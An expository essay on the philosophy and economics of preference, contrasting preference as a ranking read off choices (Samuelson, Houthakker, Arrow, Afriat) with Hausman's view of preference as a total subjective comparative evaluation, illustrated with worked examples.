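# Preference as a choice ordering and preference as a comparative evaluation

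## Two things people mean by "preference"

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. Economists use preferences to explain markets, decision theorists specify when preferences are rational, and some moral philosophers measure how well a person's life goes by how far it satisfies that person's preferences. But they disagree about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a choice ordering, a ranking of options that an observer constructs from what an agent chooses or would choose. Many philosophers treat it as a comparative evaluation, a state of the agent that ranks one alternative above another and helps to produce the choice.

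The two senses usually give the same ranking, but not always. Suppose Nora likes coffee better than tea. One morning in the office kitchen, she makes tea because she thinks the coffee has run out, though there is a full jar behind the sugar. A colleague who knows about the jar and keeps a record of what Nora drinks would note that she had both within reach and took tea. A choice ordering based only on that record puts tea above coffee, even though Nora herself rated coffee above tea throughout.

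### Alternatives, menus and rankings

An agent ranks alternatives, which theorists usually require to be mutually exclusive. Everyday talk is looser. A person who says she prefers a dog to a cat may mean that she prefers having a dog and no cat to having a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006).

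A menu is the set of alternatives open to an agent on one occasion. Nora's menu that morning was coffee, tea and water, whatever she believed was available. A choice rule maps every menu she might face to what she would choose from it. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call this a choice function and distinguish it from a preference relation, which describes "her mental attitude to all relevant alternatives". A choice rule carries no information about attitudes, because the selections could result from careful thought, habit or a mechanical linkage.

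Not every choice rule fits a ranking. For example, a voter might always pick the candidate in the middle of the field. With five candidates ordered from left to right, she picks the third, but if the two on the left drop out, she picks the fourth. No ranking fits both choices, since one puts the third candidate above the fourth and the other reverses them. With three alternatives, there are 24 possible choice rules, because there are three possible choices from the full menu and two from each of the three pairs (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). Osborne and Rubinstein point out that only six of these fit a ranking, one for each order of the three alternatives. Economists have found conditions on choices that only those six satisfy, and they use these conditions to derive a ranking from choices.

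Three relations are enough to describe a ranking. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when she ranks x at least as high as y. She strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them, written x ∼ y, when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest thinking of ≽ as a completed questionnaire in which the agent ticks one of three boxes for every pair: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable.

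Completeness means that the agent ranks every pair of options: for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. Real people leave many pairs unranked. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. This differs from indifference, which means ranking the two equally. People would be able to rank some of these pairs if they thought longer or knew more, but other pairs might stay unranked however long they thought. Incompleteness is often harmless, since a person who knows which of five things she likes best can choose well without ranking the other four.

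Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. This seemingly harmless condition can fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she clearly prefers the first.

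The best-known argument that a rational agent's preferences must be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She then has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument works only if she keeps paying however much she has already lost and doesn't notice what is going on, so it is weaker than it first appears.

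The philosopher Donald Davidson argued instead that "preferred to" has to be transitive, just as "longer than" has to be if measuring length is to make any sense. On that view, it is doubtful that the stamp collector has any preferences among the stamps, even odd ones. The sugar case counts against this strong claim, because the drinker plainly prefers the first cup to the last, however the cups in between compare.

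### What a utility function is

A utility function assigns higher numbers to alternatives that are ranked higher, so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Only a complete and transitive ranking can have a utility function, and every such ranking of finitely many alternatives has one. One way to construct it is to assign each alternative the number of alternatives, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If Nora ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, they get 3, 2 and 1. Many other sets of numbers would represent her ranking equally well.

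| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| v | 900 | 5 | −40 |

Both rows put the drinks in the same order and convey nothing else. The 900 does not mean that Nora loves coffee, nor does the −40 mean that she dislikes water. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal because changing the numbers does not change its meaning as long as their order stays the same.

The word "utility" is misleading here because economists once used it to mean pleasure, which they largely agreed people tried to maximize. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure it and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons. Later economists assign coffee a higher number because a person prefers it, whereas earlier economists had said that the person prefers coffee because it yields more utility.

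So to say that Nora maximizes utility means only that she chooses the item on the menu with the highest number. She need not seek utility, feel it, or even have heard of it. Osborne and Rubinstein write that the agent acts "as if" she maximizes the function, and add that a person who always chose whatever caused her the most pain would count as rational in this sense. The economist Amartya Sen (1977) points out in *Rational Fools* that if theorists define preference by choice and utility by preference, an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all maximize their own utility as long as their choices are consistent. This follows from the definitions, so it isn't evidence that people are selfish.

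Ordinal numbers run out when the agent is unsure what her choice will bring. Suppose that an act A leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose Nora can have tea in the kitchen for certain, or go up to the fourth floor, where she can have coffee if the machine is working and only water if it isn't. Her utilities are 10 for coffee, 6 for tea and 0 for water. If she thinks the machine has a 50% chance of working, going upstairs has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she has tea. If she thinks the chance is 80%, going upstairs has an expected utility of 8, so she goes.

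In this calculation the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If tea drops from 6 to 2, the ranking of the drinks is unchanged, but Nora now goes upstairs even when the chance is only 50 per cent. Expected utility therefore needs an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to derive such a scale from preferences among gambles. Tea gets a 6 because Nora is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of coffee and a 40 per cent chance of water. So these numbers also come from her preferences and don't measure some further thing that she is pursuing. The formula also keeps her beliefs, which enter as probabilities, separate from her ranking of the outcomes, and her mistake on the morning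 she made tea was in the probabilities.

### Advantage, choice and evaluation

*Taking Preferences Seriously* (Decancq, 2013) recounts Sen's view that economists used "preference" to mean both a ranking of alternatives by how much the agent expects to gain from them and a representation of what the agent chooses. Someone who confuses the two can easily see a person choose x, call x preferred, and conclude that she is better off with x, without checking how she is doing. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces Sen's sharpest statement of the complaint. Economists give a person a single ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarize his idea of what he should do and describe what he actually does, and Sen wrote that a man with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

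Suppose Nora knows that only one cup of coffee is left, and she leaves it for a colleague who has been up all night. She would be better off drinking it, but leaving it ranks first in her choice ordering.

The encyclopedia defines preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", which matches neither of Sen's meanings exactly. They are evaluations because they concern value rather than matters of fact, and comparative because they set one item against another. They are subjective because they belong to some agent, so "coffee is better than tea", said of the world at large, does not state a preference. This definition allows the agent to consider more than her own advantage. When Nora leaves the last cup, her evaluation can include her colleague's bad night as well as her own thirst. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference, properly understood, takes into account everything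 the agent considers relevant.

"Nora prefers coffee to tea" can describe either a choice ordering or a comparative evaluation. As a choice ordering, it describes a pattern in her selections, namely that she does not take tea when coffee is also on the menu. As a comparative evaluation, it describes a state Nora can be in even when she has no choice to make. For example, people have preferences about which prize they will win in a lottery, though they don't get to pick it. Rubinstein and Salant, in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, likewise use the term "mental preferences" for attitudes that make sense even where there is no choice to make.

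Economists ordinarily connect the two meanings by assuming that the agent is rational. Osborne and Rubinstein break this assumption into three conditions: the agent has a preference relation, is aware of the available alternatives, and chooses the one she ranks best. In the tea example, Nora fails only the awareness condition, which is enough to make her choice differ from her ranking.

### Preferring and wanting

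A want can concern a single thing, whereas a preference always needs a second thing to compare with the first. Nora can want coffee without thinking about anything else. A person can also prefer one thing to another without wanting either, as when a patient prefers a filling to an extraction.

Wanting something, however strongly, does not amount to ranking it against other things. This holds even if every want contains a comparison with going without, so that to want coffee is to prefer having it to not having it. Philosophers have tried a similar approach to the word "good". A 1919 definition, which the encyclopedia attributes to Brogan, counts a thing as good when it is better than its own negation. But Nora may want both coffee and tea, each more than its absence, and it remains open which she would put first.

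### Choices that fit a ranking

Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order. She hires the first one she finds good enough, or the last one if none is. Suppose there are four candidates, and she scores a at −1, b at −2, c at 1 and d at 3, where zero or above is good enough. She hires c whenever c applies. If c doesn't apply, she hires d if d does, and if only a and b apply, she hires b. These choices fit a complete and transitive ranking, c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a, so an economist can write down a utility function that she maximizes. But her own scores rank the candidates d, c, a, b. The ranking that fits her choices results from the alphabetical order and her stopping rule, and she would disagree with its placing c above d and b above a.

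The employer has scores of her own, but a machine may choose consistently without having anything of the kind. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stated flatly that machines, plants and institutions lack preferences as states of mind, and that for them we can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice. The 2022 revision keeps the distinction but attributes it to mentalists, who hold that preferences are real states of the agent, distinct from the choices they help to cause. Other philosophers would decide whether a machine has preferences, as they would for a person, by the role its states play in producing behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether a system whose choices fit a ranking has ranked anything, and a record of choices cannot settle that by itself.

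## Preference as a ranking read off choices

Economists in the 1870s explained what people buy by the utility they get from it. William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras assumed that the utility of a good depends only on how much of it a person has, and that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Moscati (2005) shows in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* that these assumptions guarantee that a person buys less of a good when its price rises. This is no longer guaranteed if the utility of one good can depend on the quantity of another, as the utility of milk may depend on how much tea a person has.

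After Pareto replaced measured pleasure with mere rankings, economists still had to make assumptions about those rankings to get results about demand. They assumed, for instance, that the more tea a person has, the less milk she would give up for another cup. In 1938 Paul Samuelson asked in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* why anyone should believe this, except that it led to plausible results about demand. Even the most modern analysis, he wrote, showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to drop utility and start from a condition on purchases alone.

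### The weak axiom

Economists now call Paul Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if a buyer takes bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, she never takes y when she could have afforded x.

Suppose Iris and Ruth buy only apples and pears. Each shops twice, at different prices (all in euros).

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | Cost | Cost of her other week's bundle |
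|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, week 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 3 pears | 7 | 5 |
| Iris, week 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 apples, 1 pear | 7 | 5 |
| Ruth, week 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 apples, 2 pears | 4 | 3 |
| Ruth, week 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 | 8 |

Iris violates the weak axiom. In week 1 she took the pear-heavy bundle when she could have afforded the apple-heavy one, and in week 2 she did the reverse. Liking the two bundles equally wouldn't explain her choices, because each week she could have bought the other bundle for 5 euros and spent the remaining 2 on more fruit.

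Ruth's purchases are consistent. In week 1 she chose the larger bundle over the smaller one. In week 2 she chose the smaller one, but by then apples cost 3 euros and she could not afford the larger one.

Iris's choices may still be sensible. She may have had guests in week 1 who love pears, or she may take a high price as a sign of good fruit. The weak axiom assumes a single ranking that stays the same from week to week and does not depend on prices. Her purchases show only that at least one part of this assumption is false of her.

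### Longer cycles

A buyer's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose Tom has 2 euros a week and buys one piece of fruit.

| Week | Apple | Pear | Plum | Tom buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | an apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | a pear |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | a plum |

In week 1 he bought an apple when he could have had a pear, in week 2 a pear when he could have had a plum, and in week 3 a plum when he could have had an apple. His choices form a cycle, like those of the stamp collector in the money pump, but no two of his purchases conflict. For example, he took the apple over the pear in week 1, but he couldn't afford an apple when he bought the pear in week 2.

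Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the strong axiom of revealed preference, which excludes cycles of any length. Under this axiom, if a chain of choices leads from x to y, with each bundle bought when the buyer could have afforded the next, she never buys y when she can afford x. With only two goods, the weak axiom excludes every cycle, which is why Tom's example needs three goods.

The strong axiom also implies Slutsky symmetry, a condition on demand that Samuelson's weak axiom does not imply. The weak axiom implies almost everything else that ordinal utility theory implies about demand. Suppose a buyer gets just enough extra money to make up for any price rise. Under Slutsky symmetry, a small rise in the price of apples must then change her purchases of pears by exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of pears changes her purchases of apples. Economists need this condition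 to work back from demand to a utility function. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he could not see it as "really an important problem", since he was trying to do without utility. With Houthakker's strong axiom, a theory based only on purchases has the same implications for demand as the utility theory it was meant to replace.

### Arrow's ranking from pairs and triples

Tom's cycle doesn't violate the weak axiom because he never gets to choose among all three fruits. If he were offered an apple, a pear and a plum together, whichever he took would conflict with an earlier purchase. Taking the apple, for instance, would conflict with week 3, when he bought a plum and could have had an apple.

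Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that if an agent chooses from every pair and every triple of alternatives, and her choices obey the weak axiom of revealed preference, then a complete and transitive ranking fits all her choices. The argument is simplest when she always picks exactly one item.

x ranks above y if the chooser picks x from the pair {x, y}. She picks something from every pair, so the ranking is complete. It is also transitive. Suppose she picks x over y and y over z, and is then offered all three. By the weak axiom, she can't pick y, because she has already picked x over y, and she can't pick z, because she has already picked y over z. So she picks x. She has now picked x when z was available, so by the weak axiom she can't pick z from {x, z}. She must therefore pick x from that pair, which means x ranks above z.

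The ranking also fits her choices from larger menus, as long as she still obeys the axiom. If she picks x from ten items, she can't pick any of the other nine when offered only that item and x, so x ranks above them all. The axiom needs a small change when she may find several items equally acceptable. If x is acceptable on a menu that includes y, and y is acceptable on another menu that includes x, then x must be acceptable on that second menu too. Much the same reasoning then applies.

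With three alternatives, the weak axiom eliminates 18 of the 24 possible choice rules, leaving the six that fit a ranking. In six of the eliminated rules, the choices from pairs form a cycle. In the other twelve, the choices from pairs form a ranking, but the agent does not pick the top item from the full menu. The voter who always picks the middle candidate also violates the axiom, because she picked the third candidate when the fourth was running, and later picked the fourth when the third was still running.

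Arrow's result requires choices from every pair and triple of alternatives. Ten alternatives make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and nobody will observe a person choosing from all 165 menus while her circumstances and tastes stay fixed. In practice, then, a choice ordering over even ten alternatives depends mostly on what she would choose, not on what anyone has seen her choose.

### Afriat's utility function from a list of purchases

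Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income. Sydney Afriat (1967) started from what economists usually have, a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019) sets out his theorem that a utility function fits the list if and only if the list passes a test slightly looser than the strong axiom. Under this test, if a chain of choices leads from x to y, the buyer must not have bought y when x was cheaper. The looser test lets a buyer who likes two bundles equally take either when they cost the same.

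The test is easy to run on a computer. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a version in which the economist calculates what each purchase would have cost at the prices on every other occasion and notes which alternatives the buyer passed up. A standard algorithm then traces the chains, and the economist checks whether any purchase closes a chain in the forbidden way.

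Afriat also showed how to build the function. For each purchase t, with prices pₜ and bundle xₜ, the economist looks for a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for the extra utility that one more euro would bring on that occasion. These numbers must satisfy, for every pair of purchases s and t,

Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

where pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices on occasion t. For Ruth, with both λs set to 1, the inequalities require her week 1 bundle to have a utility between 1 and 3 units higher than her week 2 bundle. Levels of 2 and 1 will do. The utility of any bundle of a apples and b pears is then the smaller of two numbers, one for each week:

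u(a, b) = min(a + b − 2, 3a + b − 4)

In week 1 Ruth had 4 euros and each fruit cost 1, so a + b could not exceed 4 and no bundle she could afford had a utility above 2. The 2 apples and 2 pears she bought have a utility of 2. In week 2 she had 5 euros, so 3a + b could not exceed 5 and no bundle she could afford had a utility above 1. The 1 apple and 2 pears she bought have a utility of 1. The construction fails for Iris because one inequality requires her week 2 bundle to have a lower utility than her week 1 bundle, the other requires the reverse, and no numbers satisfy both.

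Ruth's purchases fit other functions too. If the two levels are 4 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the same method gives v(a, b) = min(a + b, 3a + b − 4). This function fits both purchases equally well but gives a different ranking. According to u, Ruth is indifferent between 2 apples with 2 pears and 1 apple with 3 pears. According to v, she strictly prefers the first. More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but a short list is always consistent with many rankings.

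Afriat's theorem assumes only that near every bundle there is one the buyer prefers. Without that assumption, any purchases would fit the theory, because a buyer who was indifferent among all bundles could buy anything. With it, any list of purchases that fits some utility function also fits one that is continuous, always rises with more of each good, and is concave, meaning that it never has increasing returns as the buyer moves steadily from one bundle towards another. Purchases at fixed prices therefore cannot show whether a person's ranking really has these properties.

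The method yields predictions. Suppose Ruth next has 6 euros, with apples at 2 euros and pears at 1, and spends it all. She can still afford 2 apples and 2 pears. If she bought 3 apples instead, she would be choosing a bundle she passed up in week 1, when it cost less than what she bought. The same is true of any bundle on her new budget with more than 2 apples. So if she stays consistent, she will buy at most 2 apples, though her past choices do not determine whether she will buy 2, 1 or none.

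These proofs show that an agent whose choices are consistent chooses *as if* she were maximizing a function, however she arrives at those choices. This is also true of the employer who interviews in alphabetical order.

### How consistent people are

Few people pass such tests perfectly, so economists also measure how badly someone fails. A common measure, which also goes back to Afriat, is how far a person's budgets must shrink before her choices stop conflicting. Iris spent 7 euros when the bundle she passed up cost 5. If the economist shrinks her budgets to five-sevenths of what she spent, she can only just afford that bundle, and any further cut removes the conflict. Her score is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

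Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the money in that account counted. The average score was 0.881, which means the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove the conflicts between a person's choices. Scores varied considerably between people, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

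So most people come fairly close to maximizing something in this task, but many fall short. A mentalist can describe the shortfall as error, where the person has a ranking and sometimes fails to act on it. Someone who holds that a preference is only a pattern of choice can't say this, because on that view there is no ranking behind the choices. They can say that the person has no complete preference ordering over these options, or that the person's choices approximate a pattern. Random utility models make the second description precise by letting the ranking vary from one choice to the next.

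Passing the test can also mean little. If a rise in income had let Ruth afford everything she could before and more, her second purchase could not have conflicted with her first. Economists therefore need budgets that cross for these tests, so that each allows something the other rules out.

Economists long treated a household as one buyer, but according to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, the data frequently reject the conditions this implies. Many economists responded by giving each member a ranking and modelling the household's purchases as the result of bargaining. Two people who each choose consistently can together make inconsistent purchases if the stronger bargainer changes from week to week.

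### Three claims with one name

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three meanings of "revealed preference theory". One is the research programme that runs from Samuelson through Houthakker to Afriat and the tests economists use today. It supplies tools for deriving utility functions from choices and predicting choices on new menus. Economists can use these tools whatever they think preferences are.

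Another claim is that economists should use only people's choices as evidence, and leave aside what people report about themselves and what psychologists or neuroscientists find. This is harder to defend, because economic models contain utilities and probabilities that seem to describe what people want and believe, and choices are not the only evidence about those. For example, if Iris says that she had guests in week 1, that explains her purchases better than more receipts could.

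The most contested claim is that in economics a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. On this view, to say Ruth prefers x to y is just to say that she would choose x in certain circumstances where y is available. This form of behaviourism about preference is deliberately narrow, since it covers only how the word is used in economics. In Beck's example, an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that as a report of her own evaluation. She is committed only to using the word differently at work.

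If this claim is true, it helps to justify the limit on evidence. Brain scans and interviews could still help to predict what Ruth will choose, but they could not reveal a preference that was missing from her actual and hypothetical choices. The limit on evidence does not support the claim in return, since an economist may have only sales figures and still think that they are evidence of something in the buyers' heads. The theorems also do not settle whether the claim is true, because a mentalist can accept all of them and add that people who choose as if they had a ranking often do so because they have one.

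### Whether Samuelson was a behaviourist

Historians disagree about which of these claims Samuelson meant to make. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, reads the 1938 paper as an attempt at a purely behaviourist theory that did without preferences altogether. Samuelson wrote in that paper of "dropping off the last vestiges of utility analysis", and he did not use the phrase "revealed preference" until ten years later.

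In 1948 Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern". In 1950, after Houthakker had introduced his axiom, Samuelson described the programme's aim as finding "the full empirical implications" of ordinal utility for demand. Houthakker later joked that utility, the stone the builder had rejected in 1938, had become the cornerstone.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews everything Samuelson wrote on utility as a student, from 1936 to the dissertation he submitted in November 1940, and concludes that the usual picture of him as a young behaviourist is misleading. Samuelson tried conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937, but consistently favoured ordinal utility from around the middle of 1938. If so, there is no great change of mind between 1938 and 1950 to explain. The wording of the 1938 paper supports Hands, but Samuelson's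 views were still settling that year, so the paper alone is weak evidence of a lasting commitment.

Other economists at the time rejected behaviourism outright. Lionel Robbins, who did much to free economics from the theory that people pursue pleasure, called behaviourism a "queer cult" and thought that economists know by introspection that people rank things. Hands suggests that most economists wanted the scientific standing that came with observable data but were never willing to give up the idea of a consumer who freely chooses. Revealed preference theory let them have both, since "revealed" referred to something observable and "preference" to a motive.

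Whatever Samuelson thought, doing without preferences is different from saying that preferences are patterns of choice. Later behaviourists kept the word "preference" but redefined it in terms of choice, and their versions of the thesis are the easiest to assess.

### The case for behaviourism about preference

The oldest reason for reading preferences off choices is that economists can observe choices but not preferences. In their graduate textbook, quoted by Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*, Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green say that one attraction of starting from choice is that the theory's assumptions then concern things that are "directly observable". Ian Little went further in 1949, arguing that if a person behaves consistently, it must be possible to explain what she does "without reference to anything other than behaviour". Adding an unseen ranking to such an explanation seems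 to make no difference to what anyone could observe.

Identifying preferences with choices also spares economists a risky inference. A mentalist who sees Ruth take the larger bundle has to infer that she ranked it higher, and could be wrong. Beck replies that a safer inference helps only if it leads to something economists want to know, such as what Ruth will buy next or why. Arrow's 165 menus weaken the argument further, because a behaviourist who wants a complete ranking must include choices that nobody has made, and those are no more directly observable than a state of mind.

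In *Rational Decisions* (2008), Ken Binmore presents the thesis as a claim about the order of explanation. He uses the name "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the idea that a person chooses one thing over another because it has more utility for her. In his view, economists assign it the higher utility because she chooses it. This accurately describes Afriat's method. The 2 and the 1 in Ruth's utility function came from her purchases, so it would be absurd to say that she bought the fruit because of them. But something about Ruth may still correspond to the ranking, just as the number read off a thermometer corresponds to how warm the room is.

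Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the thesis its best-known defence in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). "In the standard approach," they wrote, "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous." They wanted economic models to include what affects an agent's choices, such as prices and income, but not the process by which she chooses. Such a model contains no assumptions about the brain, so neuroscientists cannot refute it by showing that the brain does not compute utilities.

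In a blog post at Econlib (2006) about an earlier version of Gul and Pesendorfer's essay, one critic calls it perfectly sensible to say that findings in one field cannot contradict another field that deals with different things, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the critic objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and psychology separate by definition. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, oppose the whole approach. They hold that preferences are as real as the electrons and magnetic fields that physicists posit to explain what they observe, and point out that psychologists have largely given up behaviourism.

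Beck describes a more modest case made by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma defends treating the mind as a black box, considering its inputs and outputs but not its contents, for three reasons. The theory becomes more general, because it applies to any consistent chooser, whatever process produces the choices. The boundary between economics and psychology stays clear. And economists can avoid committing to a particular account of how people decide, which is prudent when psychologists' accounts are in doubt.

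These are real advantages, but Beck argues that a mentalist can have them too. A functionalist holds that a state counts as a preference because of what it does, whatever it is made of. He can therefore also apply one theory to agents who work quite differently inside, leave the details to psychologists, and stay neutral about which of their accounts is right. But he cannot ignore the agent's internal workings altogether, since some internal state has to function as the preference. Beck adds two objections that most philosophers of economics accept: choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the agent believes, and a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers the objection from belief by including the agent's view of her options in the theory while keeping preference itself behavioural.

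The alphabetical employer shows both a strength and a limit of behaviourism. The ranking read off her choices (c, d, b, a) predicts every hire she makes, whereas her own scores would wrongly predict that she hires d when c and d both apply. An economist who only needs to forecast her hiring should use the first ranking and ignore her opinion of it. But suppose she starts to interview in reverse alphabetical order. She now hires d whenever d applies, then c, then a, and b only if nobody else applies, which is the order of her scores. Someone who knew her scores and her stopping rule could have predicted this change, but an economist with only the record of her earlier hires would have to observe new ones.

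## Preference as a subjective comparison of alternatives

Mentalists want a concept of preference that suits what economists do and also covers states like the employer's scores, which are not in any record of her hires. The most developed proposal is in Daniel Hausman's book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), and he has defended it since. Hausman holds that preferences, as economists use the term, are total subjective comparative evaluations.

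### The four words

In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four meanings of "preference". A landlord who gives preference to families favours them. Someone who prefers swimming to running may mean that she enjoys it more. An economist who ranks goods by what a person buys is using "preference" to mean a choice ranking. A voter who prefers one tax plan to another usually means that she thinks it better, though she expects to enjoy neither. Hausman argues that only this last sense, comparative evaluation, fits economics.

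Preferences are evaluations because they are closer to judgements than to feelings (Lehtinen, 2013, *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*). Unlike wants, they are comparative. They are also subjective, because the agent ranks the alternatives as she understands them. A man can prefer an expensive painkiller to a cheap one because he believes it is stronger, even if both packets contain the same pills.

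Most of the argument is about the word "total". A partial evaluation ranks alternatives in one respect, as when someone ranks holidays by cost. A total evaluation covers everything the agent treats as relevant to the choice, apart from her beliefs and the constraints on what she can do. It need not be careful. Hausman allows that it may rest on a whim or on ignorance, and that she might abandon it if she thought again.

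### From five assumptions to one concept

Hausman derives his account from five assumptions that economists make when they use preferences to explain and predict choices. Textbooks usually state two of them, completeness and transitivity. He finds the other three in economists' practice:

- Context independence: whether an agent prefers x to y does not depend on what else is on the menu, or on the circumstances.
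- Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- Choice determination: she never takes one alternative when she knows that she could have another she prefers. If she prefers one to all the rest and knows that she can have it, she takes it.

These assumptions do not define preference, since someone whose preferences are incomplete or unstable still has preferences. But preferences must be the kind of thing the assumptions could be true of, and Hausman thinks this rules out every account of preference except his own.

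The argument depends mostly on choice determination, the claim that preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine choices. If it holds, preferences move people to act, which a mere opinion about what is better might not do. Preferences must also be total, meaning that they include every consideration people weigh in choosing. If they left out moral commitments that affected what people do, two people with the same preferences, beliefs and constraints could choose differently, so preferences would not determine choices. Hausman (2011) writes in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* that for economists "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices".

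Hausman rejects the two definitions of preference that Sen found in economics, expected advantage and choice. A woman may prefer that one party win the Senate while knowing that the result will not affect her life, so preferring something is not the same as expecting to gain from it. And if preferring x meant choosing it, saying that she chose x because she preferred it would explain nothing.

A behaviourist can accept most of the five assumptions as conditions on choices, since Arrow's theorem derives a complete and transitive ranking from choices alone. Choice determination is harder to accept this way, because it refers to what the agent knows and treats her preference as leading to her choice. The argument therefore depends on whether economists use preferences to explain choices, as Hausman believes they do, whatever they say about method.

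Some preferences seem to violate context independence. Someone may prefer bread to cereal for breakfast only when there is butter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate the weak axiom, because she takes nothing when she could have the apple, and takes the apple when she could still have taken nothing. The usual remedy is to describe the alternatives more finely. Taking the last piece of fruit is then a different alternative from taking one of two pieces, and she can consistently rank it below taking nothing.

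This remedy has no natural stopping point. In one of Hausman's examples, whether Jack prefers one scoop of ice cream or two depends on how much he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. To satisfy context independence fully, Jack would have to rank complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. Thoma doubts that anyone has attitudes to such finely described alternatives, and Hausman agrees that such a ranking is an idealization. But if every difference in the menu creates a new alternative, no two choices can conflict, and the assumption excludes no pattern of choice. To apply it, an economist has to decide which differences matter to Jack, and so has to know something about how Jack sees his options.

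Even with few alternatives, a total ranking can be hard to form. Suppose Lena is comparing three flats.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Light | C | A | B |

If Lena prefers whichever flat of a pair is better in more respects, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of her partial rankings is complete and transitive, but her total ranking is cyclic. According to the encyclopedia, Steedman and Krause (1986) proved more generally that no rule for combining partial rankings meets four plausible conditions and also produces a complete and transitive total ranking. Lena can avoid the cycle by scoring each flat in each respect and adding up the weighted scores. But she needs to know how much rent a brighter room is worth to her, and adding works only if the answer doesn't depend on how big the room is.

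Hausman concedes that "a remarkably finely tuned gut" could give a person a complete and transitive ranking of everything. But he thinks the only plausible explanation for such a ranking would be that she had somehow weighed all the competing considerations. He concludes that nobody has such a ranking, because nobody can weigh them all. The five assumptions come closest to the truth in small, familiar choices, such as choosing a car from a short list.

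### A promise kept against inclination

Marta has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday. The day turns out sunny and she would much rather go to the sea, but she helps him move.

Most people would say that Marta preferred to go to the sea but kept her promise to help. Hausman calls the ranking behind this remark an overall evaluation. It combines many things that matter to her, such as the weather, the swimming and her bad back, but leaves out the promise, which competes with it. Her total evaluation includes the promise and ranks helping above going to the sea. Hausman takes preferences to be total evaluations, so in his sense Marta did what she preferred, though not in the everyday sense.

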